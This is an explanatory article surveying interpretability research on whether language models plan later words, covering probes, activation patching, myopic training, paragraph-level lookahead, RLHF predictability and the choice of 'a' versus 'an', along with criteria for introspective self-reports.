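# Whether language models plan their sentences ahead, and what their self-reports and ours reveal about it

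## What it would mean for a language model to plan a sentence

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by repeating this step hundreds or thousands of times. People who learn this often conclude that such a system cannot plan, because if it only ever produces the next token, the end of a sentence doesn't exist inside the model until the model reaches it.

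That may be true of some models and some sentences, but it does not follow from the way the models work, and researchers have tested it over the past few years. They look for signs of upcoming words in the numbers a model computes, alter those numbers to see whether the text changes, and ask models what they were about to write. Psychologists have long done similar work on people, measuring how much of an utterance a speaker prepares before starting to talk. Three questions need separate evidence: whether an observer can decode upcoming content from a model's internal state, whether the model uses that content to produce its text, and whether the model's reports about its plans depend on that content.

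### How a model produces text

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Texas". Software splits it into tokens and converts each token into a long list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer two components add something to it. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that handles each position separately, transforms what has accumulated there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe the update at layer ℓ as a running sum:

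h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

Here h is the hidden state, or activation, which is the list of numbers at one token position after one layer. Each component adds its output to the running total, so information from an early layer can persist into much later ones.

At the top of the stack, only the hidden state at the last position matters for the next token. *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (2024) gives the standard formula:

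P(next token | text so far) = softmax(h·W + b)

The matrix W and the offset b turn the hidden state into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities. After "The capital of Texas", the token drawn will usually be "is". The software adds the new token to the text and repeats the loop until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

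Intermediate results carry over from one round to the next, along with the new token. In these models, no position attends to later ones, so adding a token never changes the hidden states at earlier positions. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that software can therefore store the earlier results and reuse them. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), the store holds two vectors for every past token at every layer. The key governs how strongly later positions attend to that token, and the value is what they take from it. So a model writing the sixth word of a sentence can use intermediate results from the first word, including results that had no effect on which first word it wrote. If a representation of "Austin" forms at the word "Texas", the model can still use it when naming the city.

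The random draw of each token limits what any plan could be. A hidden state depends only on the text up to its own position, and the next token is drawn afterwards. So a hidden state can at most represent where the text is heading, and an unlikely draw can send the text somewhere else.

### What "token by token" does and does not imply

Saying that a language model works "token by token" can mean that it commits to its output one token at a time, which is true by construction. People often also use the phrase to mean that the model represents nothing about later words before it reaches them. That is an empirical claim, because a model that generates one token at a time can still represent later words in advance. Whether a given model does so depends on the weights it learned in training.

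Developers train a language model on existing text, adjusting its weights to make the actual next token more probable at every position. This can still encourage planning, because a prediction late in a passage draws, through attention, on hidden states from earlier positions. Adjustments that improve the late prediction therefore also change the earlier computation. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two ways in which early hidden states might come to serve later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at an early position because it will be useful later. In the "breadcrumbs" case, what it computes for the present token also happens to be useful later. To tell them apart, they trained models "myopically", blocking the error at later tokens from adjusting earlier hidden states. They found little pre-caching in language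 models the size of GPT-2, an early and small model, and more in larger ones.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that training on existing text also gives a model less reason to plan, because the model does not have to continue from its own mistakes. If it would have written "a" where the coming noun needs "an", the training text still supplies "an", and the model makes its next prediction from the correct text. They suspect that models trained on their own output, through reinforcement learning, have more reason to plan. This is a conjecture, but it is a good reason not to assume that a result from one kind of model holds for all of them.

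### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a language model as doing latent planning only if its representation of a later word or concept has two effects. The representation must cause the model to output that word or concept at a position beyond the next token, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to write a context that leads up to the word or concept and makes it fit, which they call backward planning.

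Their counterexample to a looser definition is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could predict many of its future tokens from its hidden states, since a 4 means that 8 and 10 will follow. But the model only needs to add two to the latest number at each step. The 10 doesn't have to influence the 6 or the 8, so the observer has found a regularity in the sequence rather than a plan.

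The Texas prompt shows why they want the backward condition too. A model may well have a representation of "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from naming Austin two tokens later. That would be forward planning. For backward planning, the same representation would also have to make the model write "is", which is unlikely because anyone can predict "is" without knowing the capital of Texas. A real case of backward planning would be a model choosing "an" over "a" because it is going to write "accountant".

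One could object that this standard is too strict. A person who has chosen the last word of a sentence and trusts that the rest will follow has surely planned something. Hanna and Ameisen answer that planning means working out the steps towards a goal, and a stored goal is not yet a step. Either usage is defensible as long as we distinguish the two conditions, since a model can meet the forward condition and fail the backward one.

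The alternative to planning is improvisation: the model chooses each word when it is due, and no earlier representation of the goal shapes the words before it. A fluent sentence is compatible with both. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the contrast into a test that they could run over many prompts. They work with features, interpretable components of a hidden state that an auxiliary network extracts. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it meets two requirements:

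- The feature's direction, translated into vocabulary scores, puts the later token among the top few.
- Subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

This is easier to automate than Hanna and Ameisen's definition but in one respect weaker, since it requires only that the words in between change, not that they suit the goal. It also misses a plan at any position where the next word would be the same without it. Nainani and colleagues classify a case as "can't say" if the later token already appears in the prompt, since the feature may just be tracking the earlier mention, or if the subtraction reduces the output to nonsense.

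### Decodable and used

To test whether a property can be decoded from a model's hidden states, researchers usually train a small classifier called a probe. They collect hidden states from many texts, label each one with the property (say, the word the model wrote five tokens later), train the probe on some of the examples and score it on the rest. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. If a linear probe scores well, the hidden states contain the information in an accessible form.

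A probe may also do well because it is flexible enough to memorise its examples or work out the answer itself, which is why Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control with random labels. The gap between the probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones, called its selectivity, is the part that can be attributed to the model. As in the 0, 2, 4, 6 case, a probe for planning may also be predicting later text from clues in the current text that the model will use only when it reaches that point.

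Hanna and Ameisen seem to have run into this problem when they followed up an earlier claim that models plan the content of a story. They gave models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They used a probe to predict, from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, which of four common animals the model would write. For Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer, while guessing among four animals gives 0.25 at best. Then they replaced the hidden states at that token, at every layer, with those from a story that had led to a different animal. For every model they tested, the other story's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original animal usually stayed.

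The animal could be decoded at that position, but the model mostly did not depend on that position to produce it. Most likely, the last token had gathered hints from the opening sentence, while the model could still attend to the opening sentence itself. Hanna and Ameisen note that the replacement worked somewhat better in Llama-3 than in the other models, and that several separate representations may contribute, so the experiment does not rule out every kind of preparation.

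A model's representations can also affect its answer when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, altering the representations of the image regions containing the objects flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the representations of those regions, but altering them no longer affected the answer.

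A failed probe is therefore weak evidence too. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) probed a model's hidden states for routes that the model could have taken through a small symbolic world but did not. In the best-controlled version, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, against 50% for chance, a difference too small to count as detection. Sion does not conclude that the model represents no such routes, because the result shows only that this probe failed to detect them in the cases tested.

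### Intervening on hidden states

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and watch the output. In steering, they replace the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average hidden state over texts that have some property minus the average over texts that lack it. If adding a direction for "night" reliably produces sentences that end in "night", that direction can influence the ending.

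Steering a model towards a word does not show that the model relies on a representation of that word when left alone, because a strong enough push may produce the word in a model that never prepares anything. Better evidence comes from removing a representation that is already there, by subtracting an active feature or deleting the hidden state's component along a probe's direction. But a negative result is ambiguous here too, since Barez and colleagues warn that a model may hold the same information in several places, so that deleting one copy changes nothing. They also warn that steering can disturb several features at once or work through pathways the model does not normally use.

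Activation patching uses a real hidden state instead of a made-up direction. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on a second prompt, overwrites the hidden state at one chosen layer and position with the saved one, and lets the model continue. If the output shifts towards what the first prompt would have produced, the information at that spot affects the output. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use this test to define a causally active planning site, which they distinguish from a mere "planning-compatible representation" that a probe can find. In their experiments on rhymed couplets, the two coincided in only one model.

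Patching also has limits. A hidden state encodes more than the planned word, and overwriting it replaces everything else too. The experimenter also has to choose where to patch, and a null result at one position is little evidence about the others. The evidence for planning is strongest when the methods agree: a probe or feature reveals the word early, removing its representation keeps the word out of the output, substituting the representation of another word makes the model write that word instead, and the words in between change to fit.

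### What makes a self-report informative

One could also ask a model what it intends to write and why. Models readily answer such questions, but their training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and a model can imitate those descriptions whatever is going on inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, proposes four criteria for telling an introspective report from an imitation.

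To count as introspection, a self-report must be accurate and grounded, meaning that the state it describes helps cause the report, and a different state would have led to a different report. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is accurate but not introspecting, because it says this as a result of training, without inspecting its own architecture.

Lindsey's third criterion, internality, requires that the state influence the report through processes inside the model, not through text the model has already written. A model fails this criterion if it reports that someone has bypassed its safety training only because it sees strange replies earlier in the conversation, since any reader could notice the same. The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register the fact about its own state internally before or while it reports it.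 Suppose an experimenter stimulates the part of a model that makes it say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" because the question invites that phrasing, then add "love" only because the stimulation pushes it to say that word, without registering anything about its own state.

This last problem especially affects reports about plans. A representation counts as forward planning only if it pushes the model towards a certain word, so if someone asks the model what word is coming, that push may produce the right answer without any self-monitoring. Lindsey therefore asks a question whose answer the push cannot directly produce, such as whether the model notices any unexpected thought. He still treats the resulting evidence for metacognitive representation as indirect.

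Privileged access is a separate requirement. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with hunger. You know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or words. The paper proposes a strict version for language models, in which the model can recover a quantity because its internal states encode it, but an outside observer who has only the input and output texts cannot reliably do so.

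Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which an accurate description of an internal state is enough if a causal process links the state to the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report by way of the thermometer reading, but they argue that this isn't introspection. They require the process to be more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

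Their experiment tested whether models could judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly each token is drawn. Four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text. This comparison is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because no model did better than chance. There is also little reason to expect a model to detect its temperature, since the software applies it after the last layer and it never enters the hidden states that produce the token.

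A planned word is a fairer target because, if it exists, it would be in those hidden states. But anyone can read the word once the model has written it, and before then another model given the same half-sentence may guess it just as well. A test of privileged access to plans therefore has to either compare the model's answer with an outsider's guess, or change the plan and check whether the model's report changes to match when the visible text doesn't reveal the change.

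## Reading upcoming words from hidden states in ordinary prose

After the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", a language model will usually write "New York City". The hidden state at "in" must contain information about "New", because the model computes the next token from it. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked in *Future Lens* whether that hidden state also contains "York", and more generally how much of the coming text an observer can recover from a single position. They studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, on passages from the Pile, the text collection used to train it. These passages did not call for planning the way a rhyme does.

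### Decoding the token after next

The simplest tool was a linear probe. One version predicted scores for the later token directly. Another predicted the last-layer hidden state at a later position, which GPT-J's output layer then converted into a word.

They also used a form of activation patching, moving the hidden state at "in" to the last token of a generic phrase such as "Tell me something about", at the same layer, and letting the model continue. Nothing in the generic phrase suggests New York, so if the model then produces "New York City", the information came from the transplanted state. Because a generic phrase may not draw the information out well, they also trained ten artificial tokens to replace it, optimising them separately for each layer so that the model would reproduce the later token.

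This learned prompt predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time at its best layer, the fourteenth. At that layer, the linear probes were correct about a quarter of the time and the generic phrases about a fifth. Guessing from counts of how often one token follows another gives 20.1%. Accuracy for the token after next peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. Long names like "New York City" do not explain the result, because accuracy on them was similar or slightly lower (44%).

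These figures somewhat overstate how well the hidden state predicts upcoming words. Pal and colleagues tested only points where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. In the transplant tests, they also supplied the tokens in between, so the model already had "New" in its context when it had to produce "York". A fair comparison would be a run with "New" but without the transplanted state, and the figure from token counts is only a rough substitute. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%.

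The transplant is an intervention, but it doesn't test whether GPT-J uses the stored information when processing the original passage. When the model predicts "York" there, it can attend to "New" and "Madison Square Garden", so it may not need what it computed about "York" at "in".

### How training on the next token can reward preparation

In training, the loss at each position is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. In the phrase "in New York", representing "York" at "in" can reduce the loss there only if it helps the model predict "New". But it can also reduce the loss at "New", where the model has to predict "York" and attends back to "in".

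Wu, Morris and Levine write this out in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*. Let ℓ(j) be the loss at position j, and let ∇(i)ℓ(j) be the effect on that loss of changing the weights as the model uses them at position i. Training then follows the sum

∇ℓ = Σ ∇(i)ℓ(j), over all pairs of positions with j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction. Only the terms with j > i can produce pre-caching, because they change an earlier computation to improve a later prediction.

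A breadcrumb is information that helps a model predict the next word and also turns out to be useful for later words, so it doesn't require planning ahead. For example, registering that the subject of a sentence is plural helps a model predict both the next word and the verb several words later. The information about "York" in the hidden state at "in" may well be a breadcrumb too, since representing the city's whole name is a good way to predict "New".

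Myopic training deletes the terms with j > i, but a myopic model can still attend to earlier positions. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, which Wu, Morris and Levine call the myopia gap, therefore measures how much pre-caching lowers the loss.

To check that the method can detect pre-caching, Wu, Morris and Levine built an artificial task that requires it. At each position the model receives a random number x and a switch. When the switch is off, the right answer is x. When it is on, the right answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. A two-layer model will struggle to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when the switch comes on. The ordinary models seem to have learned to do this. After the first layer, linear probes could read off sin(10x) for the current number, although the current answer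 never depends on it. This happened even when the switch was on only one time in a hundred, so the models never used about 90% of the stored values. The myopic models did little better than a model that always answers zero. In models trained to multiply, the researchers also found signs that pre-caching makes filler tokens useful. Filler tokens have no content but give the model more positions at which to compute.

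Ordinary text gave a different result. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 (124 million parameters, or adjustable weights) on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and a model that could not use earlier positions 5.33. Access to the earlier text therefore lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model got all but 0.12 of that reduction from breadcrumbs. Preparing for later tokens also barely worsened the ordinary model's next-token predictions. When they gave a new model the ordinary model's hidden states for the past and trained it only to predict the next token, its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower.

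Wu, Morris and Levine continued the training of models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the myopia gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. These models had all already been trained in the ordinary way, because the dataset was too small to train the larger ones from scratch. The gap therefore shows what a model loses when further training stops rewarding preparation, which may differ from what it would have lost by never learning to prepare. The passages were again 64 tokens long, too short to show preparation over several paragraphs.

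### From exact words to topics

*Future Lens* looked no more than four tokens ahead. Ma and Rui tested longer distances as a control for their experiments on rhyme. They had three models, each from a different family, continue passages from the Pile. They then trained linear probes on 1,000 of the continuations to predict, from each hidden state, the token the model would write k positions later. The share of cases in which the correct token was among the probe's top five predictions fell steadily as k grew. At k = 8, the probes did no better at any layer of any model than a baseline that uses only token frequency. Distance alone can't explain this, because similar probes did much better on rhyme words about as far ahead.

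The control is good evidence that models do not routinely encode the exact word eight tokens ahead in a form that a linear probe can read. It is weaker evidence against preparation in general. A thousand passages is not much training data for a probe that must choose among all the tokens in a vocabulary. Also, many of the tokens eight places ahead will be words like "of" or "had", whose positions depend on the exact phrasing of the words in between. A model could represent the subject of the next paragraph before any of those words are determined.

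Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for content of that kind. They saved the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, at the blank line between two paragraphs, before the model had written any of the second. They then tried to reconstruct the second paragraph in two ways. First, they transplanted the hidden states into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty context and let it write. Second, they trained a linear map on 100,000 samples to convert the hidden states into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the meaning of a text. A separate model then turned the embedding back into prose.

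To put the results on a meaningful scale, they also gave the model the first few tokens of the real paragraph, with no other context, and let it guess the rest. The similarity scores compare embeddings of the resulting text and the real paragraph:

| What the model or decoder had to work with | Average similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Transplanted hidden states | 0.43 |
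| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the hidden states | 0.55 |
| All of the preceding text | 0.82 |

The claim that the model has a "lookahead" of five to ten tokens comes from this comparison. It means that the hidden states are about as informative about the paragraph as its opening words are, not that they contain the next ten words.

The hidden states mostly contain the subject of the upcoming paragraph. With another language model as judge, 76% of the paragraphs from the linear map were at least in a related field, compared with 51% when the model saw ten real tokens. But only 3% of the linear map's paragraphs shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 15% for the transplanted states and 17% for five real tokens. In one example, the real paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The linear map produced a paragraph about a 2019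 poetry conference in Cologne, and the transplanted states produced a conference report with blanks for the year, the place and the speakers.

Decoding an outline of the entire text from the hidden states at the end of the prompt worked less well. The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the decoded outlines shared even minimal detail with the original. An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, was decoded as one about small dinosaurs.

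The baseline with no context is easy to beat, because a hidden state at a paragraph break carries information about the text so far. Anyone who has read half an article on migraines can guess that the next paragraph will be about migraines. Some of what the decoders recovered may therefore be the document's subject rather than a plan for the next paragraph.

A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the subject at the break. Pochinkov and colleagues had Google's Gemma 2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. They then transplanted hidden states from tokens around the break. Averaged over 20 pairs, the similarity of the resulting text to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model forms its plan for a paragraph just in time. When they replaced a token five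 places before the real break with an artificial break, the similarity there was 0.45, so the break itself can sometimes prompt the model to change topic.

The method probably exaggerates how sudden the change is. A hidden state from the middle of a paragraph makes the model continue that paragraph, so any information the state contains about the next topic is unlikely to appear in the output. Still, a model has little need to carry the second topic through the first paragraph if it can attend to the request again when the second paragraph starts.

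### Horizons and unused alternatives

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, argue that the distance a model prepares for depends on what it is writing. They avoided training a probe to predict a chosen target, since the probe may do some of the work itself. Instead, they trained a network to compress whole blocks of hidden states into a limited set of codes, and measured how much the codes for two blocks have in common. The measure is mutual information:

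I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log [p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))]

Here p(a,b) is how often code a for one block occurs together with code b for the other. The result is zero if the two are independent and grows as one becomes more informative about the other. In this study, A summarises everything the model computed over the prompt in all layers below the last, and B summarises the last-layer hidden state from which the model chose a particular later token. The reported values are fractions of the largest value in the same experiment, so they can be compared only within that experiment.

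Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks. The first was to continue sentences from an invented grammar, a controlled stand-in for natural language. The hidden states over the prompt shared the most information with the first token the model wrote, and about a fifth as much with the token ten places later. The second task was to write a path through a network from a fixed start to a fixed goal, given a list of the connections in random order. When the path had two unknown stops, the hidden states over the prompt shared more information with the second stop than with the first. With four unknown stops, the shared information stayed comparatively high along the whole path. The researchers suggest that the models work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

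They also trained versions of these models to predict several upcoming tokens at once, which directly rewards preparing for later tokens. On the grammar task, this barely increased how far ahead the models prepared, and across the experiments the results did not differ consistently from those of ordinary training.

The route-finding result shows that training on the next token doesn't prevent a model from preparing for later ones when a task rewards doing so. It is weaker evidence about prose, which is more like the grammar. Mutual information between the hidden states over the prompt and the model's later choices also doesn't prove planning. Both depend on the prompt, so they can share information even if the model works out each stop only when it gets there. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues treat mutual information as a means of comparison, not as a direct measure of planning.

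The same networks made it possible to test whether a model represents answers it doesn't give. Each network had two correct routes and a dead-end decoy, and the three shared no intermediate stops. When a model wrote one correct route, its hidden states over the prompt shared more information with the other correct route than with the decoy. For models with ordinary training, the ratio between the two was 7.6 on short routes and 1.45 on long ones.

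A model that simply registers which stops connect to the goal would have information about both routes, even if it never weighed one against the other. Sion, whose later probe for unchosen routes performed at chance, describes how easily tests for such weighing go wrong. In Sion's first experiment, a probe on the hidden states identified the unchosen route in 2% of matched pairs, while a baseline that used only the prompt and the model's choice identified it in 19.5%. A follow-up showed that a decoder could find the unchosen route by elimination once it had identified the chosen one, so a successful probe would not have shown that the model had considered the alternative.

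### Properties of the whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended probing to complete responses. They trained probes on a model's hidden states over the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict an attribute of its response, such as length. If a probe makes non-trivial predictions, they conclude that the model plans its response.

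Probe results are hard to interpret because prompts reveal a lot about responses. A request for a haiku will get a short answer and a request for an essay a long one, so a probe can predict length from a model that has only registered the type of request. A probe's accuracy counts as evidence of planning only if it beats the best guess someone could make from the prompt alone. Even then, the model may not use the information that the probe decodes.

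Hanna and Ameisen tested this claim with the experiment on animals in children's stories. The probes did about as well on Qwen3 8B and 32B, two open models from Alibaba, as on Llama-3, but their F1 scores stayed below 0.5 on the other models. Replacing the hidden states at the end of the prompt changed the animal in any way in fewer than 30% of cases.

They add an argument from the stories. In one of them, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage where a girl and her father are polishing a car. Almost any animal could be small and curious, so nothing before the word "fox" suggests a fox in particular. This is evidence only against backward planning, since a writer can choose a fox early without hinting at it. The case against forward planning rests on the replacement experiment, which tested a single position.

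Neither argument applies directly to length, because length is not a word the model outputs. A comparable test would be to steer hidden states along the direction a probe associates with long responses, and check whether responses get longer while staying on topic.

### Why chat models are easier to read ahead

Models used as assistants have usually had further training after learning to continue text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes responses, and developers adjust its weights to make it more likely to write the kind people prefer. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, used the linear probes from *Future Lens* to compare Llama 2 7B before and after RLHF. The probes used a hidden state four layers below the top to predict the tokens one, two and three places beyond the next token. They were more accurate for the RLHF model on its own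 text than for the base model on its own text, both with prompts from the Pile and with requests to an assistant.

One explanation is that RLHF teaches a model to plan, which would fit Hanna and Ameisen's conjecture that models trained on their own output have more reason to do so. But RLHF also makes text more predictable, which would make later words easier to decode even if the model doesn't plan. When continuing its own text, the RLHF model gave its top choice an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base model. *Future Lens* had already found that later tokens are much easier to decode where the model is confident.

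A crossover test by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained probes to predict the RLHF model's text from the base model's hidden states, and vice versa. The probes predicted the RLHF model's text more accurately. That text is therefore relatively easy to predict even from the hidden states of a model that did not write it, and those hidden states can hardly contain the RLHF model's plans. Li and colleagues also attribute the probes' success to the RLHF model's text being more predictable.

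Li and colleagues nevertheless think this predictability has a function. They collected 100 responses to each of 80 prompts and found that the RLHF models kept returning to the same phrases. On average, the most common 10-gram (a run of ten words or word pieces) appeared in 60% of the responses to a prompt. When asked to compare Python and JavaScript, the model produced several long passages word for word and in the same order in most of its answers, with varying text in between. The base models showed no such structure. Li and colleagues call the repeated passages "anchor spans" and regard them as an implicit blueprint. They think a system that has to act coherently over a long stretch needs to make its own future predictable, so that its current actions suit its later ones.

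A set of fixed passages could work like an outline, or it could arise without one if each passage makes the next very likely, as a model that only adds two goes from 4 to 6 to 8. A hundred similar responses are compatible with both explanations. Telling them apart would require finding a representation of a later fixed passage in the hidden states before the model reaches it, removing that representation, and checking whether the model still arrives at the same passage.

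## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

When a language model continues "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. If the noun will be "accountant", only "an" is correct. English rarely requires less planning than this, because the model only has to plan one word past the article. Mistakes are also easy to spot.

### Why next-token prediction rewards looking ahead

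Suppose a model is certain to write an article next, and only four words could come after it. The probabilities here are invented:

| Word after the article | Probability (invented) | Article it needs |
|---|---|---|
| accountant | 0.50 | an |
| auditor | 0.10 | an |
| bookkeeper | 0.25 | a |
| clerk | 0.15 | a |

The right probability for "an" is the total probability of the words that need it:

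P(an) = Σ P(w), over all words w that begin with a vowel sound

In this example, the probability of "an" is 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. A model that doesn't use the coming word might instead give "an" its overall frequency among articles, say 20%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the article that actually appears. The average loss would be 1.05 for this model and 0.67 for one that gives "an" 60%, so training rewards taking the coming word into account. This reward comes from predicting the article itself, so it would remain even under the myopic training of Wu, Morris and Levine, which removes any reward for helping later predictions.

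We can't tell from the sum how a model arrives at 60%. The model could represent "accountant" and work out the article from that. It could also have learned that "an" tends to follow descriptions of financial work, and predict "an" without representing any noun, which would be improvisation.

*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, an early attempt to find the mechanism, explained only the last step. The researchers gave GPT-2 Large a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%, but it preferred "a" when the prompt named a lemon tree instead. Setting one neuron in the lemon-tree run to its value from the apple-tree run recovered half of the difference between the two articles' scores. That neuron adds almost directly to the score of "an", but the researchers did not establish what activates it.

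They also found that GPT-2 Large rarely ranked "an" as the most likely next token. In about 10 million tokens of text, "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. Even a perfect predictor would probably rank "an" first less often than it occurs, because "an" ranks first only when the words that could follow it are together more likely than any other continuation.

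### Features for the coming noun

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the missing step in the Qwen-3 models. They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which require "an". Each prompt began with one solved example, because without it the models did not infer that they should write an article. In a second task, the models continued passages such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there". The next verb depends on the number that follows it, as in "is 1" and "are 3".

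In both tasks one form is much more common, and all the models usually produced it where it was correct. They differed on the rarer form. Recall here means the share of cases needing a form in which the model chose it:

| Model size (parameters) | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | zero (always "a") | very low |
| 4 billion | intermediate | just below chance |
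| 8 billion | intermediate, but higher | perfect |
| 14 billion | above 0.8 | perfect |

The small models struggled even though they could do the arithmetic. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, right or wrong, these models still wrote the correct number almost every time, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They did not use the number to choose the verb, perhaps because they worked it out only after the verb was in place. Training as an assistant made no consistent difference, as the base models were slightly better at "an" and the assistant versions were much better at "is".

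To see how the successful models chose the article, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that reproduce an MLP's output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They traced which features activate other features and which raise the scores of possible next tokens. In the largest model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", and they activate other features that raise the score of "an". The accountant features seem simply to represent the word, and are not reserved for planning.

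Next they altered these features. They counted a feature as planning-related if it was active at "is" and either it raised the score of the planned noun or the noun appeared in at least half of the ten texts that activated it most. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting these features to zero lowered the probability of "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five sharply raised the probability of "an", even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying randomly chosen active features did not help.

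On prompts that need "a", neither change had much effect, although about as many noun features were active. This is probably because "a" is the default, and the model needs the noun only to override it. A correct "a" is therefore little evidence of planning. On those prompts, the noun representation seems to fail the backward condition, because the model would have written "a" without it.

The 4B and 8B models seem to fail partly because the noun features are missing when needed. On "an" prompts, many of these features were active when the models chose correctly, and far fewer were active when they chose incorrectly. The two smallest models rarely had any active.

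A Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la", worked much less well. Recall of "la" never rose above 0.6, few noun features were active, and altering them changed little. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the Qwen-3 models are not very good at Spanish. Some of the features they found responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender and so does not determine whether the article should be "el" or "la".

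### Whether the noun acts through an intermediate step

These results have a less interesting explanation. An active feature adds a direction v to the hidden state. If w is the output layer's vector for "an", the feature changes that token's score directly by an amount proportional to

v·w

If the "accountant" direction happens to partly align with the vector for "an", the feature will automatically make "an" more likely. The model would then need only a general mechanism that makes both articles more likely whenever an article should come next. The noun would still influence the article, which is all the backward condition literally requires, but no part of the model would be computing which article the noun takes.

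To test this, Hanna and Ameisen altered the noun features again while holding all other features at their original values, so only the direct effect remained. Removing the noun features now did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, probably the ones that raise "an".

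In another experiment, they strengthened noun features while a model was continuing unrelated children's stories. The model often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence that noun features alone do not make the articles more likely. It also suggests that the mechanism only chooses between "a" and "an" where an article is already expected.

The direct route matters more in Chinese, where a measure word comes between a number and a noun, much like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". In ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one planned noun and added those for another. The smallest model then wrote the measure word they expected in 20% of cases, and the largest did so in 52%. When they froze the other features, the effect was still about half as large. They suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that a noun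 feature can directly raise their probability.

### Whether "an accountant" is a single stored phrase

Perhaps the model stores "an accountant" as one item, like a long word that takes several tokens. Writing "an" would then require no more planning than writing the first half of a word.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is a much less plausible unit. This supports their reply, but "there is 1" is itself a fairly common phrase. Another of their results shows that the choice of noun doesn't depend entirely on the article. When they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases, compared with over 80% after the right one.

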